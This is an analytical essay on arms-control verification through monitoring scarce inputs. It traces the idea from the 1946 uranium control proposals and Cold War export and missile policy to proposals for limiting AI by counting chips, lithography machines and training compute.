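# Verifying limits on dual-use technology by monitoring scarce inputs: arms-control practice and AI compute

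## What verification must show, and the case for monitoring scarce inputs

In arms control, rival states agree to limit weapons or the means of making them. Such an agreement is worth little to either side without evidence that the other side is keeping it. Specialists distinguish monitoring from verification. Monitoring means collecting evidence through satellites, sensors, inspections or exchanges of records, and verification means judging from that evidence whether a party is keeping the agreement.

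The judgement is hardest for dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Inspectors can look for a banned type of missile, but under a treaty that bans bombs and permits power stations, they must inspect mines, factories and reactors that could serve either purpose. Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, called the peaceful and military development of atomic energy "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent". The problem also arises well outside nuclear technology. Harvey (1994), in *Application of Verification to Dual-Use Technology Export Controls and Related Issues*, warned that shrinking defence budgets were pushing the Pentagon towards commercial suppliers, and that the closer the defence and commercial industries grew, the harder it would be to confine an exported item to civilian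 work.

One response is to track only the few inputs that the weapon requires and that few can make, rather than every part. Planners have argued for this since 1946, and the same argument now underlies proposals to limit artificial intelligence by counting computer chips. The argument is good, but its conclusion is easy to overstate.

### What counts as enough evidence

No monitoring system can prove that a rival never cheats, and governments have not usually asked for that. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the United States has called a treaty effectively verifiable when it was confident of detecting a militarily significant violation in time to respond and offset the threat. Harvey set the same standard for dual-use goods that a buyer diverts to its army. Meeting this standard depends on how large a violation must be to matter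 and whether others can detect it and respond before the cheater benefits. A small hidden stock that might be tolerable under a limit of thousands could be disastrous under a limit of zero.

National technical means are the least intrusive form of monitoring. A state uses its own satellites, sensors and signals collection, without entering the other side's territory. In the 1972 Interim Agreement on Soviet and American missiles, whose text the Aerospace Corporation (2021) reprints, each party promised not to interfere with the other's technical means or impede them by deliberate concealment. The promise did not require changes to existing construction or assembly practices, so work that had always been done under a roof could stay there. The negotiators also did not define the technical means. The Stockholm research institute SIPRI found this strange, because the treaties define far more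 trivial items in meticulous detail, and expected it to lead to friction.

Because satellites cannot show what is in an inventory, treaties from the 1980s on also required the two sides to exchange data and admit inspectors to confirm it, according to the Congressional Research Service. Inspectors can check declared activity, which a party reports and opens to inspection, by measuring what is at a plant and comparing it with the plant's records. Undeclared activity is not reported, so somebody must first suspect a location before inspectors can find it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found no known major failure in the strongest nuclear verification systems, whereas an older system that concentrated on declared civilian plants repeatedly missed undeclared ones. The strongest systems' record is encouraging but limited, because it covers at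 most a few known attempts at serious violation and would not include any that stayed secret.

In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) complains that AI writers who borrow from this history tend to mix two traditions. In the first, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks inside a state that a civilian nuclear programme stays civilian. In the second, arms-control treaties let states check each other's compliance with agreed limits on weapons or tests. A deal between rivals over AI chips would need elements of both, because the chips are civilian goods and the limit would bind competing states.

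### The argument and its premises

The scarce-input argument runs as follows, with X standing for a material, machine or product.

1. The capability needs X.
2. Few producers can make X.
3. Monitors can see X or count it.
4. No substitute for X is near.
5. Therefore, whoever controls X controls the capability, whatever happens to the other parts.

Each premise rules out a way to evade monitoring. If the capability needs X, no route to the weapon can bypass it. The small number of producers excludes inputs such as screws, steel and ordinary electronics, which thousands of firms sell for ordinary purposes and no inspectorate could follow. Visibility excludes inputs that are scarce but can't be counted, such as an engineer's experience. The absence of a near substitute, the only premise about the future, means that no party can escape the limit by inventing an alternative during the life of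 the agreement.

Nuclear material is well suited to monitoring. According to Baker, the IAEA tracks uranium and plutonium because obtaining them in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb, design and assembly are relatively simple, and both materials are fairly rare and give off radiation.

A little algebra shows how much follows from the premises. Suppose that each forbidden weapon needs at least *k* units of X. Let *d* be the most that a state could divert from its declared stock without anyone noticing, and *u* the most that it could hold undeclared. The number of forbidden weapons *N* then obeys

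*N* ≤ (*d* + *u*) / *k*.

If a weapon takes 10 units (*k*), and monitors could miss 20 units of diversion (*d*) and 30 units of hidden stock (*u*), the state could build at most five. *k* does not fall towards zero because the input is necessary and lacks substitutes, and *d* and *u* stay small because it is scarce and visible. The argument therefore supports a ceiling on the number of weapons, which is less than the "control" in its conclusion. The ceiling is only as good as the estimate of *u*, which has to include everything the state made before the agreement began. Whether five weapons would matter depends on the weapon, which the inequality does not measure.

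### Uranium in 1946

The Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946 contains an early and careful version of the argument. Five consultants to the US State Department wrote it for a committee under Dean Acheson. David Lilienthal of the Tennessee Valley Authority chaired the group, which included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer.

Barnard and colleagues started from the fact that uranium was the only natural substance that could sustain a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. They reasoned that protection against misuse would be vastly harder if atomic energy might soon come from clay or iron. Thorium, a more abundant metal, could not sustain a chain reaction by itself, but it could yield explosive material with a fair amount of uranium to start the process. The consultants therefore wanted thorium controlled too, as insurance against uranium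 that slipped through. Rich deposits of either metal occurred only under special geological conditions, which limited the area to survey. The consultants claimed that their scheme was valid only for "the next decade or two".

They were too confident that nobody would reproduce the fusion of light nuclei on earth in the foreseeable future, but the United States exploded a hydrogen device in 1952. Their argument still held, because a hydrogen bomb needs a fission bomb to ignite it.

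Although the consultants had found an almost ideal input to monitor, they unanimously concluded that inspection alone offered no prospect of security as long as nations could produce fissionable material themselves. Every stage from ore to weapon needed some control, and no single point was reliable enough to be the only safeguard. Inspectors would have to know the field as well as the operators did, since they could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Guarding one plant for separating uranium by gaseous diffusion would take an estimated 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as meters. The consultants doubted that able scientists would want the job. They also thought that questioning a nation's good faith every day would feed the suspicion that drives states to cheat.

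Their remedy was an international Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium and thorium. It alone would mine and refine them, enrich uranium, run the reactors that make plutonium, and do research on atomic explosives. Nations could keep the activities that the consultants judged safe, such as work with radioactive tracers, small research reactors, and power reactors running on material treated to make it unsuitable for bombs. A state that seized the material from one such power reactor would need perhaps two or three years to make a small number of weapons. But each kilowatt from a safe reactor required about a kilowatt from a dangerous one, so roughly half of atomic power would have been an international monopoly.

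Giving the Authority the sole right to mine uranium would make verification much easier. If nations could also mine it for peaceful ends, inspectors would have to establish the purpose of each mine. Under the Authority's monopoly, opening any other uranium mine would itself be a violation, so inspectors would not have to wait to see where the ore went. The consultants had changed the legal rule to make the evidence easier to interpret, without restricting the movement of I-beams or blueprints.

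### Why the Baruch Plan failed

President Truman gave the negotiation to Bernard Baruch, an adviser to several presidents. According to the Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch accepted most of the consultants' plan but added penalties for violators, which the consultants had deliberately left out. The penalties would be "immediate and certain", and no veto in the UN Security Council could stop them. Historians at Los Alamos National Laboratory add that the ban on vetoes also covered inspections. Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that states would first agree to a convention banning atomic weapons and only then adopt measures to ensure that it was observed.

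The order of disarmament and verification mattered a great deal. Under Baruch's proposal, the United States would eliminate its stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Moscow would have had to open its territory and give up its programme while Washington still held bombs. Under Gromyko's proposal, Washington would have had to disarm before anyone could verify Moscow's compliance. The American offer had a drawback for Washington too. The consultants conceded in *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Atomic Archive) that any such plan would probably hasten the end of the US monopoly. Acheson's committee estimated that the first disclosures could shorten a capable rival's five-year programme by as much as a year.

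Ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the report containing Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council then blocked the plan. A different sequence probably would not have saved it. Soviet documents in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* show that Stalin approved a proposal for permanent international control with special inspection bodies in November 1946. But he had launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. The Department of Energy historians find no American willingness to make concessions on the staged transfer while American forces were demobilising and Soviet troops remained in Europe.

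Uranium remained indispensable, so none of this contradicts the consultants' physics. But the episode shows that choosing the right input to control does not give states a reason to accept that control. This fits Panda's broader conclusion that the main obstacles to nuclear verification have been political.

### Know-how and keystone equipment

Thirty years later the Pentagon used similar reasoning to work out which elements of advanced technology the United States should keep from communist states. The Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976) drew on four panels covering airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. It is usually called the Bucy report, after J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments, who chaired the study.

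All four put design and manufacturing know-how first. Taking a finished product apart rarely revealed how its maker had produced it, and know-how, once released, could not be taken back. The task force ranked 17 channels by how well they transfer technology. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, ranked highest. Sales of products alone ranked near the bottom, a little above trade exhibits. The task force called its own ranking arbitrary. Its panels advised the government to free most product sales, but their members came largely from companies with such products to sell, which may have influenced the advice.

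The report's more durable idea is keystone equipment, the machine that completes a production line and allows its full use. This machine is important because it is unique. If it is the only one on the line that isn't general-purpose, a government needs to monitor only that machine. This extends the scarce-input argument up the supply chain to the equipment used to make the input.

The Defense Science Board task force wanted to preserve lead time, the years by which one country's technology is ahead of another's. It would refuse exports that gave the receiving country a revolutionary jump, but could approve those that moved it further along a path it was already on. It dismissed promises about how exports would be used. Sellers of large computers to the Soviet bloc had kept staff on site and filed detailed monthly accounts of machine time, but the task force still thought that nobody could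 be sure of detecting diversion. Sellers also had an obvious conflict of interest, because they had to report their own customers.

Judged against the premises, know-how is a poor subject for a treaty because, although it is necessary and few people have it, nobody can count it. A government can withhold know-how before it leaves the country but can do little else to control it. Keystone equipment can be counted, because each machine has a serial number and a physical location.

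### Denial and verification

Bucy's task force was designing a policy of denial, which keeps an input from a rival without the rival's consent, whereas verification requires that consent. The two are easy to confuse because both can focus on the same machine. A government that controls the world's supply of a vital tool can deny it to a rival by refusing to sell, and may know a good deal about the rival's capacity. But this control gives the rival no evidence about what the government does at home, so verification between rivals needs access to the inputs of both.

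The Baruch Plan either confused verification with denial or was suspected, with good reason, of doing so. The Wilson Center documents record that the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned it as a device for preserving the American nuclear monopoly. In a smaller case from the early 1990s, the United States preferred denial even though a form of verification was on offer. When Russia sold cryogenic rocket motors to India's space programme, an adviser to President Yeltsin called for close international supervision of the sale. Harvey reports that this did little to reassure Washington, which imposed sanctions on the Russian seller and the Indian buyer.

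Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, reviewed the record since the early Cold War and concluded that cooperation worked better than denying access to technology. Arrangements that allowed trade under agreed rules and safeguards were weaker than some governments wanted but lasted longer and achieved more. Denial slowed determined states but rarely stopped them. The comparison is complicated because cooperative regimes may have lasted partly by requiring less. The researchers also found that denial spurred the targeted states to develop the technology themselves, which can end the scarcity that a later agreement would depend on.

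### The AI hardware in outline

Software is easy to copy, and Gallagher and colleagues expect that attempts to deny access to an almost wholly software-based technology will fail. The case for monitoring AI rests on its hardware, so Baker limits his proposals to models that developers train on thousands of specialised chips.

A training run is the process that produces such a model. Computers process large amounts of text, images or other data and repeatedly adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Engineers measure the size of a run in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a chip specialised for this arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a common reference point, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision typical of training. Ten thousand H100s running for 100 days at 40 per cent of that speed would complete about 3.5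 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A chip this fast stands idle if data reach it too slowly. To prevent this, manufacturers use high-bandwidth memory, a stack of memory chips mounted beside the processor in the same package. Both the processor and the memory are made in fabs, factories that build circuits layer by layer on silicon discs. The fab projects a pattern of light onto the disc to draw each layer, a step called lithography. For the finest layers of advanced chips, manufacturers use extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. These use light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and can print smaller features in one exposure than older ultraviolet machines can. They come close to what Bucy's panels meant by keystone equipment.

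The chips used to train an AI model also run the finished model for its users, which is called inference. Inspectors who count a state's chips can therefore work out the most training it could do in a given time, but not whether it did any.

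## Choosing the input to monitor

Most dangerous technologies need several inputs that few producers can make, so a regime's designers have to choose which to monitor. They can test each input against the four premises of the scarce-input argument: the capability needs the input, few producers can make it, monitors can see or count it, and nothing can soon replace it. Three more tests matter once inspectors have to monitor the chosen input.

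The input should be slow to replicate. If a state could build its own source within a few months, monitors at the known factories would learn of the new one too late. The input should also be separable from civilian use, either because monitors can tell forbidden uses from permitted ones or because most civilians don't need it. And inspectors should be able to examine it without seeing much else, since a navy won't open a shipyard full of submarines to let a rival count the battleships there.

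Some of these tests matter more than others. An unnecessary input is useless as a control point even if it passes the other six, because a cheater can do without it. Poor separability is less serious, since negotiators can sometimes restrict an input regardless of its purpose. The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants did this when they proposed to forbid all national uranium mining.

### Why the dual-use label explains little

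Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, so calling a technology dual-use cannot explain why states succeeded in limiting some weapons and failed to limit others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) replaces the label with two variables that correspond closely to separability and safe inspection.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Vaynman and Volpe judge it by four attributes: the physical characteristics of the two versions, how far their development paths overlap, how differently their owners deploy them, and how quickly one can be converted into the other. Warships score high because they carry heavy guns and armour that freighters lack. Biotechnology scores low, partly because the dangerous agents are microscopic.

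Integration is how widely a state's forces and economy use the technology. The relevant attributes are its range of uses and the cost of each additional unit, since cheap technologies spread. Nuclear technology has enormous consequences but low integration, because it has few uses and is usually kept separate from other activities, while drones have many uses in many places. Vaynman and Volpe score military and civilian integration separately.

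Monitors need more information to detect a violation when distinguishability is low, and the same information reveals more about weapons and industries outside the agreement when integration is high. Vaynman and Volpe predicted a different outcome for each of the four combinations of these two variables.

| Zone | Distinguishability | Integration | Predicted prospects for agreement | Episodes | Support for the prediction |
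|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | High | Low | Best, with many ways to verify | 2 | 2 strong |
| Detection constraint | Low | Low | Modest, with intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities | 6 | 4 strong, 2 neutral |
| Disclosure constraint | High | High | Modest, with national intelligence or restricted inspection | 16 | 13 strong, 3 neutral |
| Dead zone | Low | High | Worst | 5 | 4 strong, 1 moderate |

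To test the predictions, they tried to list every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform since the industrial revolution. They checked the list against the full text of every arms-control agreement from 1816 to 2010 and arrived at 24 technologies. Five of these (biotechnology, drones, firearms, rockets and space technology) changed so much that they split each into two periods, giving 29 episodes in total.

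The permissive zone contains long-range rockets after 1970 and space technology before 1970, and states reached agreements on both. The dead zone contains cyber weapons, drones since 2006, motor vehicles, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. The only agreement in the dead zone is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no verification protocol.

Most conventional weapons, from aircraft and artillery to lasers and ships, fall under the disclosure constraint. In eight of these cases, states agreed on limits and relied entirely on their own intelligence to verify them. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 capped the tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers without any inspectors, because a battleship under construction does not look like a merchant ship. In seven more cases, states accepted inspectors but restricted them. Under the Korean armistice, for instance,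 inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

Nuclear technology is the most instructive case in the detection zone. The same plant can enrich uranium for a power station or for a bomb, and outsiders cannot tell from a distance which it is doing. But states let inspectors in because a tour of a reactor reveals little about their tanks or aircraft. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but Vaynman and Volpe found no sign in the record that Bonn feared for its security beyond the civil nuclear programme.

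Vaynman and Volpe find strong support in 23 of 29 episodes, but this is weaker evidence than it seems. In the detection zone, they count both the failed missile talks of the 1960s and the successful Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as strong support. Either outcome fits their prediction of "modest prospects", so most of the evidence lies in how governments argued, which takes more judgement to score than whether they signed. They also count motor vehicles as strong support for the dead zone, but they list no failed negotiation over vehicles as they do for cyber weapons, drones and satellites, so states may simply never have wanted to limit vehicles.

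Vaynman and Volpe hold politics constant in theory and ask what technology adds, without claiming that it decides outcomes. The rocket and space cases are the most useful for answering this question because the technology changed while the two main parties stayed the same.

### Rockets before and after 1970

A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit can, with modest changes, carry a warhead to another continent. Early space launchers were often modified missiles. A Soviet R-7 launched Sputnik in 1957, and Atlas missiles lifted the first American astronauts into orbit. In 1962 American intelligence analysts reported that they had identified the main Soviet space facilities, but that the civilian and military programmes used the same boosters and launch sites, so they could not tell a rocket's purpose from its location.

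In January 1964 President Johnson proposed to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva that the two superpowers freeze their long-range and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences at existing levels. Space launches would continue with no limit on the number of boosters, so a state could stockpile space boosters and later fit them with warheads.

The American answer was to monitor the shared input. According to the US papers that Vaynman and Volpe cite in their appendix, which date mostly from 1965 and 1966, each side would:

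- declare its factories for missiles and for space boosters;
- give notice of its plans to produce space boosters;
- announce every launch and let observers see the vehicle beforehand;
- explain the intended use of each space booster, so that none could go into a hidden reserve.

Moscow rejected inspection and the talks failed. Vaynman and Volpe attribute this largely to the shared boosters, which made intrusive inspection necessary, but their appendix gives other reasons. The Soviet Union was behind in missiles and expected to catch up, so a freeze would have kept it behind. In July 1964 the US arms-control agency warned that inspecting re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, might reveal sensitive details of American designs. There are also signs that Washington would not have carried out its own proposal. Because several causes were each enough to prevent a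 deal, the failure can't show that separable boosters would have produced one.

Over the following years, the two kinds of rocket became less alike in design and operation. Space launchers became larger to lift heavier loads. They kept liquid fuel, which crews pump in at the pad, and flew from well-known sites after days of preparation. Missiles had to survive an attack and launch at short notice, so the superpowers moved them into hardened underground silos and later onto mobile launchers, and increasingly gave them solid fuel. By 1971, American analysts could tell the two apart by their designs and facilities.

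The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the strategic arms agreements of the 1970s limited missiles without them. Later treaties did include inspections of military missiles, but the inspectors did not need access to civilian space launchers.

Satellite surveillance also improved in these years, and the two arsenals approached parity. Either change could have made agreement easier. Vaynman and Volpe reply that the 1971 estimate attributed the analysts' confidence to differences between the rockets rather than to better cameras. That is good evidence that separation helped, though it doesn't show how much.

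Space rockets and missiles diverged because engineers wanted bigger payloads and generals wanted missiles that would survive an attack. The separation helped arms-control negotiators, although nobody made it for that purpose. It may not last. The appendix describes closer links between space and missile production in China, Iran and North Korea, and Iran has launched satellites from mobile vehicles. Someone choosing a control point should therefore treat separability as something that can change over time.

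### Satellites and the rockets that carry them

Space technology moved in the opposite direction. Early satellites did one job each, and their orbits and radio signals often revealed what it was. American officials were confident that they could spot a Soviet bomb in orbit, so the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit without including provisions for verifying orbiting objects.

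In the 1970s crewed spaceflight turned to space stations, and manoeuvring close to other spacecraft became a routine part of civilian missions. A craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Satellites also became essential to armies, navies and commercial firms, so inspecting them would have exposed much more than before.

The superpowers tried to limit anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89, and failed each time. Soviet negotiators kept asking to put the US Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans insisted that it was a civilian vehicle but struggled to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, because systems built for other missions could also attack satellites. Inspections might have helped, but the administration thought that the information they disclosed could create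 an unacceptable risk.

The end of détente, the usual explanation for these failures, fits them poorly. The same two governments signed the SALT II treaty on missiles in June 1979, while their anti-satellite talks were stalled, and the last round of talks failed in the years when they agreed to elaborate inspections of missiles. These comparisons hold the politics roughly constant, so they are more persuasive to sceptics of technological explanations than the overall tally of 23.

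Once satellites had become hard to tell apart, the rockets that launched them looked like a better place to check. Every satellite needs a rocket to reach orbit, few states can build large ones, and launches are very conspicuous. In the late 1980s the Soviet Union proposed that international inspectors examine payloads before launch to confirm that they were not weapons. Twenty years earlier, the American freeze plan had similarly asked for observers to see each vehicle on the ground.

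The launch vehicle passes the tests of necessity, scarcity and visibility as a control point for weapons stationed in orbit. It does less well against anti-satellite weapons in general, because a missile can strike a satellite without entering orbit and a laser can attack from the ground. Separability is also a problem. Launch brings every payload to one place, but an inspector there still has to decide whether a spacecraft with a docking arm is a repair vehicle or a weapon. The owner of a secret reconnaissance satellite would also object to inspection. Pre-launch inspection therefore suits a ban on something unmistakable, such as a nuclear warhead, much better than a ban on the ability to interfere with satellites.

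### What the 29 episodes leave out

Rockets and satellites count as weapon platforms in the dataset. Vaynman and Volpe exclude components that cannot be weapons by themselves, and they exclude means of production as a separate category. The 29 episodes therefore do not directly test whether states can control a weapon by monitoring a scarce part or machine.

The appendix gives quick scores for some excluded items. It rates semiconductors and high-performance computers as hard to distinguish and highly integrated, which would put both in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe warn against reading much into this, because nobody had seriously considered limiting such goods and states gained little from mutual restraint. Counting the absence of agreements as evidence would therefore make the theory look stronger than it is.

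Two cases in their material come closer. In the nuclear episode, they scored the capacity to produce fissile material, which is a scarce input, and states accepted intrusive inspection of it. In Germany after 1919, Allied inspectors had to check some 7,000 factories and separate general-purpose machinery from machinery made especially for arms, such as lathes for gun barrels. They found this very hard because many machines could do both kinds of work. Ordinary lathes were also not scarce, and the Allies' power to enter almost any factory did not make up for these problems.

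### Biological weapons, where nothing is scarce

Inspectors have even less to count in biology. Many pathogens occur in nature, and a small sample can be grown into a large stock. The fermenters used to grow it also make vaccines, antibiotics and beer. A plant could produce an illicit batch, sterilise its tanks and return to legal work, and its accounts would show no missing material.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans biological weapons but created no inspectorate. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a vast secret weapons programme. In the 1990s the parties negotiated a protocol that would have added declarations and site visits. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheaters and would put biodefence work and commercial secrets at risk. That December the American delegation proposed ending the negotiating mandate, and the parties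 suspended their review conference in disarray.

Politics played a large part in this. The new Bush administration distrusted multilateral arms control, the drug industry feared for its trade secrets, and governments disagreed about whether members should drop export controls on one another. Many US allies were ready to continue with the protocol, and the technology did not force Washington to refuse. But refusal was easy to defend because nobody could promise that inspectors would find a violation.

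Vaynman and Volpe rate both chemical weapons and modern biological weapons as hard to distinguish, little used by armies, and closely related to a huge civilian industry. Yet they place biological weapons in the dead zone and chemical weapons in the detection zone, where the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has an intrusive inspection regime. Their two variables do not explain this difference, but the scarce-input tests explain at least some of it. A militarily useful stock of nerve agent takes tonnes of particular precursor chemicals, which a treaty can list and inspectors can account for, whereas a culture of anthrax can start from a vial.

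### The candidates for AI

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the standard case for computing power, or compute, as the control point for AI, based on four properties. Compute is detectable because large installations are physical. It is excludable because a chip in one owner's rack cannot also be in another's. It is quantifiable in operations per second, memory and communication bandwidth. Its supply chain is concentrated and has several bottlenecks. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these advantages to the same degree, since anyone who obtains a copy can share it and still keep it.

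These properties concern whether monitoring compute is feasible. Sastry and colleagues argue separately that compute is necessary for advanced AI, observing that more training compute has consistently produced more capable systems. They concede that compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and that an unforeseen technique might greatly improve a model with little additional compute.

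Military and civilian uses of compute are hard to tell apart, which is its weak point as an input to monitor. *The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey, 2024) applies Vaynman and Volpe's idea of distinguishability to AI, and rates algorithms very low, data low, and compute low to medium. Armies may prefer rugged chips of older designs in the field, but intelligence analysis and weapons research can run on the same chips as a commercial chatbot. Hickey worked at OpenAI, one of the companies that any regime would cover, when he wrote the paper.

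The table applies all seven tests to ten inputs. The scores are rough judgements. "Partly" under civilian use means that civilian AI needs the item but most ordinary computing doesn't.

| Input | Necessary | Few makers | Visible or countable | Slow to replicate | Hard to replace | Separable from civilian use | Safe to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
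| Advanced fabs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| High-bandwidth memory | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Advanced packaging | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Finished AI chips | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Large data centres | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Electric power | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Yes |
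| Training data | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Algorithms | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | No | No |
| Skilled staff | Yes | Partly | No | Yes | Partly | No | No |

Lithography machines are the easiest item to track. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet type and sells it to a handful of customers, which is why Hickey compares tracking these machines to tracking uranium. Monitoring them has two drawbacks. First, chipmakers can produce fairly fine layers with older machines by exposing the same layer repeatedly, as a Chinese manufacturer did for the Huawei phone chip that worried American officials in 2023. Second, inspectors can use a machine count to estimate how many chips a state could make from now on, but not how many it already has.

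Finished chips do better on that point because models are trained on them directly. Monitors can count both old and new chips. They can also ignore most of the world's electronics. Sastry and colleagues describe US export rules that took a similar approach, focusing on data-centre chips and leaving gaming chips largely alone. However, the boundary has to be updated as consumer chips get faster. Chips are also small enough to smuggle, unlike lithography machines.

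Memory and packaging pass some of the same tests and provide a second way to count chips. If a country's factories use far more high-bandwidth memory than its declared chips require, inspectors should ask where the rest went. Power and data centres aren't scarce in the relevant sense, because many firms can construct a building and aluminium smelters also use a great deal of electricity. But inspectors can use a very large electrical load with no declared purpose to decide where to look.

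The best input to monitor is probably finished chips, with lithography machines and fabs monitored as a check on future supply. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) gives a reason to think that such a regime could tolerate some leakage. Training a leading model takes a large quantity of compute, so a few smuggled chips are of little use to a violator who wants to train one. This argument applies only before training is complete, because running a finished model takes much less compute than training it, and the model is a file that can be copied. Meta tried to restrict access to its LLaMA language model in 2023, but somebody leaked it onto a public forum.

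Vaynman and Volpe are more pessimistic. They expect AI to land in the dead zone, because military and civilian systems differ in their code, which no government will show to a rival, and they advise states to regulate behaviour instead of capabilities. This is a serious problem for a treaty that bans only military AI, but less serious for one that limits the size of everyone's training runs or the number of everyone's chips, because inspectors would not have to discover the purpose of a run. Lamberth and Scharre point out that Cold War treaties did this with missiles. Negotiators were worried about nuclear warheads, which were hard to verify from outside, so they limited whole classes of missile, whatever their payload.

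That solution has much greater drawbacks for AI. Intermediate-range missiles had little civilian use, but a ceiling on advanced chips would restrict medical research and office software along with weapons, and the companies that lost business would resist it. Separability still matters when a rule applies regardless of purpose, because it determines how much peaceful activity the rule restricts.

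### Whether counting AI is a category error

An objection from July 2026 rejects the exercise altogether. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, writing for the National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, accuse both Washington and Beijing of a category error. Arms control, they argue, counts weapons and caps them. AI is a general-purpose capability, and states compete over the industrial inputs to it: compute, fabs, talent and energy. The same model can draft a legal brief in the morning and a phishing campaign at noon, and an inspector would find the same inventory at both times. (They disclose that the AI model Claude largely wrote the passage containing this argument, from a conversation with one of them, and that they edited it.)

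The serious proposals for limiting AI count chips. Nobody can count AI itself as one counts missiles, but monitoring an input to a general-purpose technology is an established practice rather than a category error. Inspectors of civilian nuclear programmes account for uranium and plutonium, which can fuel power stations as well as bombs. Hickey suggests that nuclear technology has clear lines between weapons and power, but the American officials whom Vaynman and Volpe quote from the 1950s and 1960s expected a peaceful programme to look almost exactly like the early stages of a military one.

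Dodge and Hochberg also weaken the claim. They say that computing time, talent and power generation do not lend themselves to inspections or ceilings, but then recommend strict export controls on chips, tools, cloud access and skilled people. Export controls require someone to identify the item and find out who has it. They could correctly answer that denial, unlike verification, works without the rival's cooperation. But their own examples show how incomplete denial is. Singapore charged three men in 2025 over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and Reuters found at least eleven Chinese entities seeking access to such chips through cloud services.

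Their political argument is stronger than the logical one. They expect China to sign an agreement and cheat while American courts enforce it at home. The choice of input affects how large the cheating must be before someone notices, but it cannot remove that risk. They also cite Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 proposal to share nuclear technology for civilian use, some of which ended up in weapons programmes. That is a good reason to be careful about what is given away under an agreement, but it has less bearing on whether what members already own can be counted.

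Compute differs from fissile material because each bomb needs its own plutonium, while a model needs its training compute only once and its owner can then easily copy the file. A ceiling on chips limits how many large models a state can train and how many copies it can run at a time, but a state may need to violate the ceiling only once to get the model it wants.

The other difference is that using a chip does not consume it. Suppose a treaty forbids any training run of 10²⁶ FLOP and a state hides 10,000 H100s, each working at 40 per cent of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and finish the forbidden run in about 290 days. With only 1,000 hidden chips, the same run takes nearly eight years. Either way, the state keeps its chips and can start again, so a limit on hidden chips means little unless it specifies a period of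 time.

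## Setting the unit of count, the limit and the warning time

A rule about a scarce input needs a unit for counting it, a quantity large enough to matter, and a deadline for inspectors to detect a breach. The deadline matters as much as the quantity. If a state can turn a diverted input into a weapon in ten days, inspectors who visit once a year will discover the diversion too late, however accurately they count.

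### Nuclear material

Safeguards under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty aim at the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", but the document containing this phrase defined neither "timely" nor "significant". *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) reports that an advisory group of experts worked on the problem for several years. In 1977 the group gave the IAEA provisional values for a significant quantity, the detection time, the probability of detecting a diversion, and the probability of a false alarm. The experts meant these values as guidelines for planning inspections.

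The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of material from which the possibility of making a nuclear explosive "cannot be excluded". For plutonium this is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235, it is 25 kg of that isotope. Both figures allow for material lost in processing and machining, so neither is a critical mass, the smallest amount that can sustain a chain reaction. For uranium that a state would still have to enrich, the significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, roughly the amount in ten tonnes of natural uranium or in 375 kg of uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent. Counting the useful isotope instead of total weight lets the IAEA measure both materials on the same scale.

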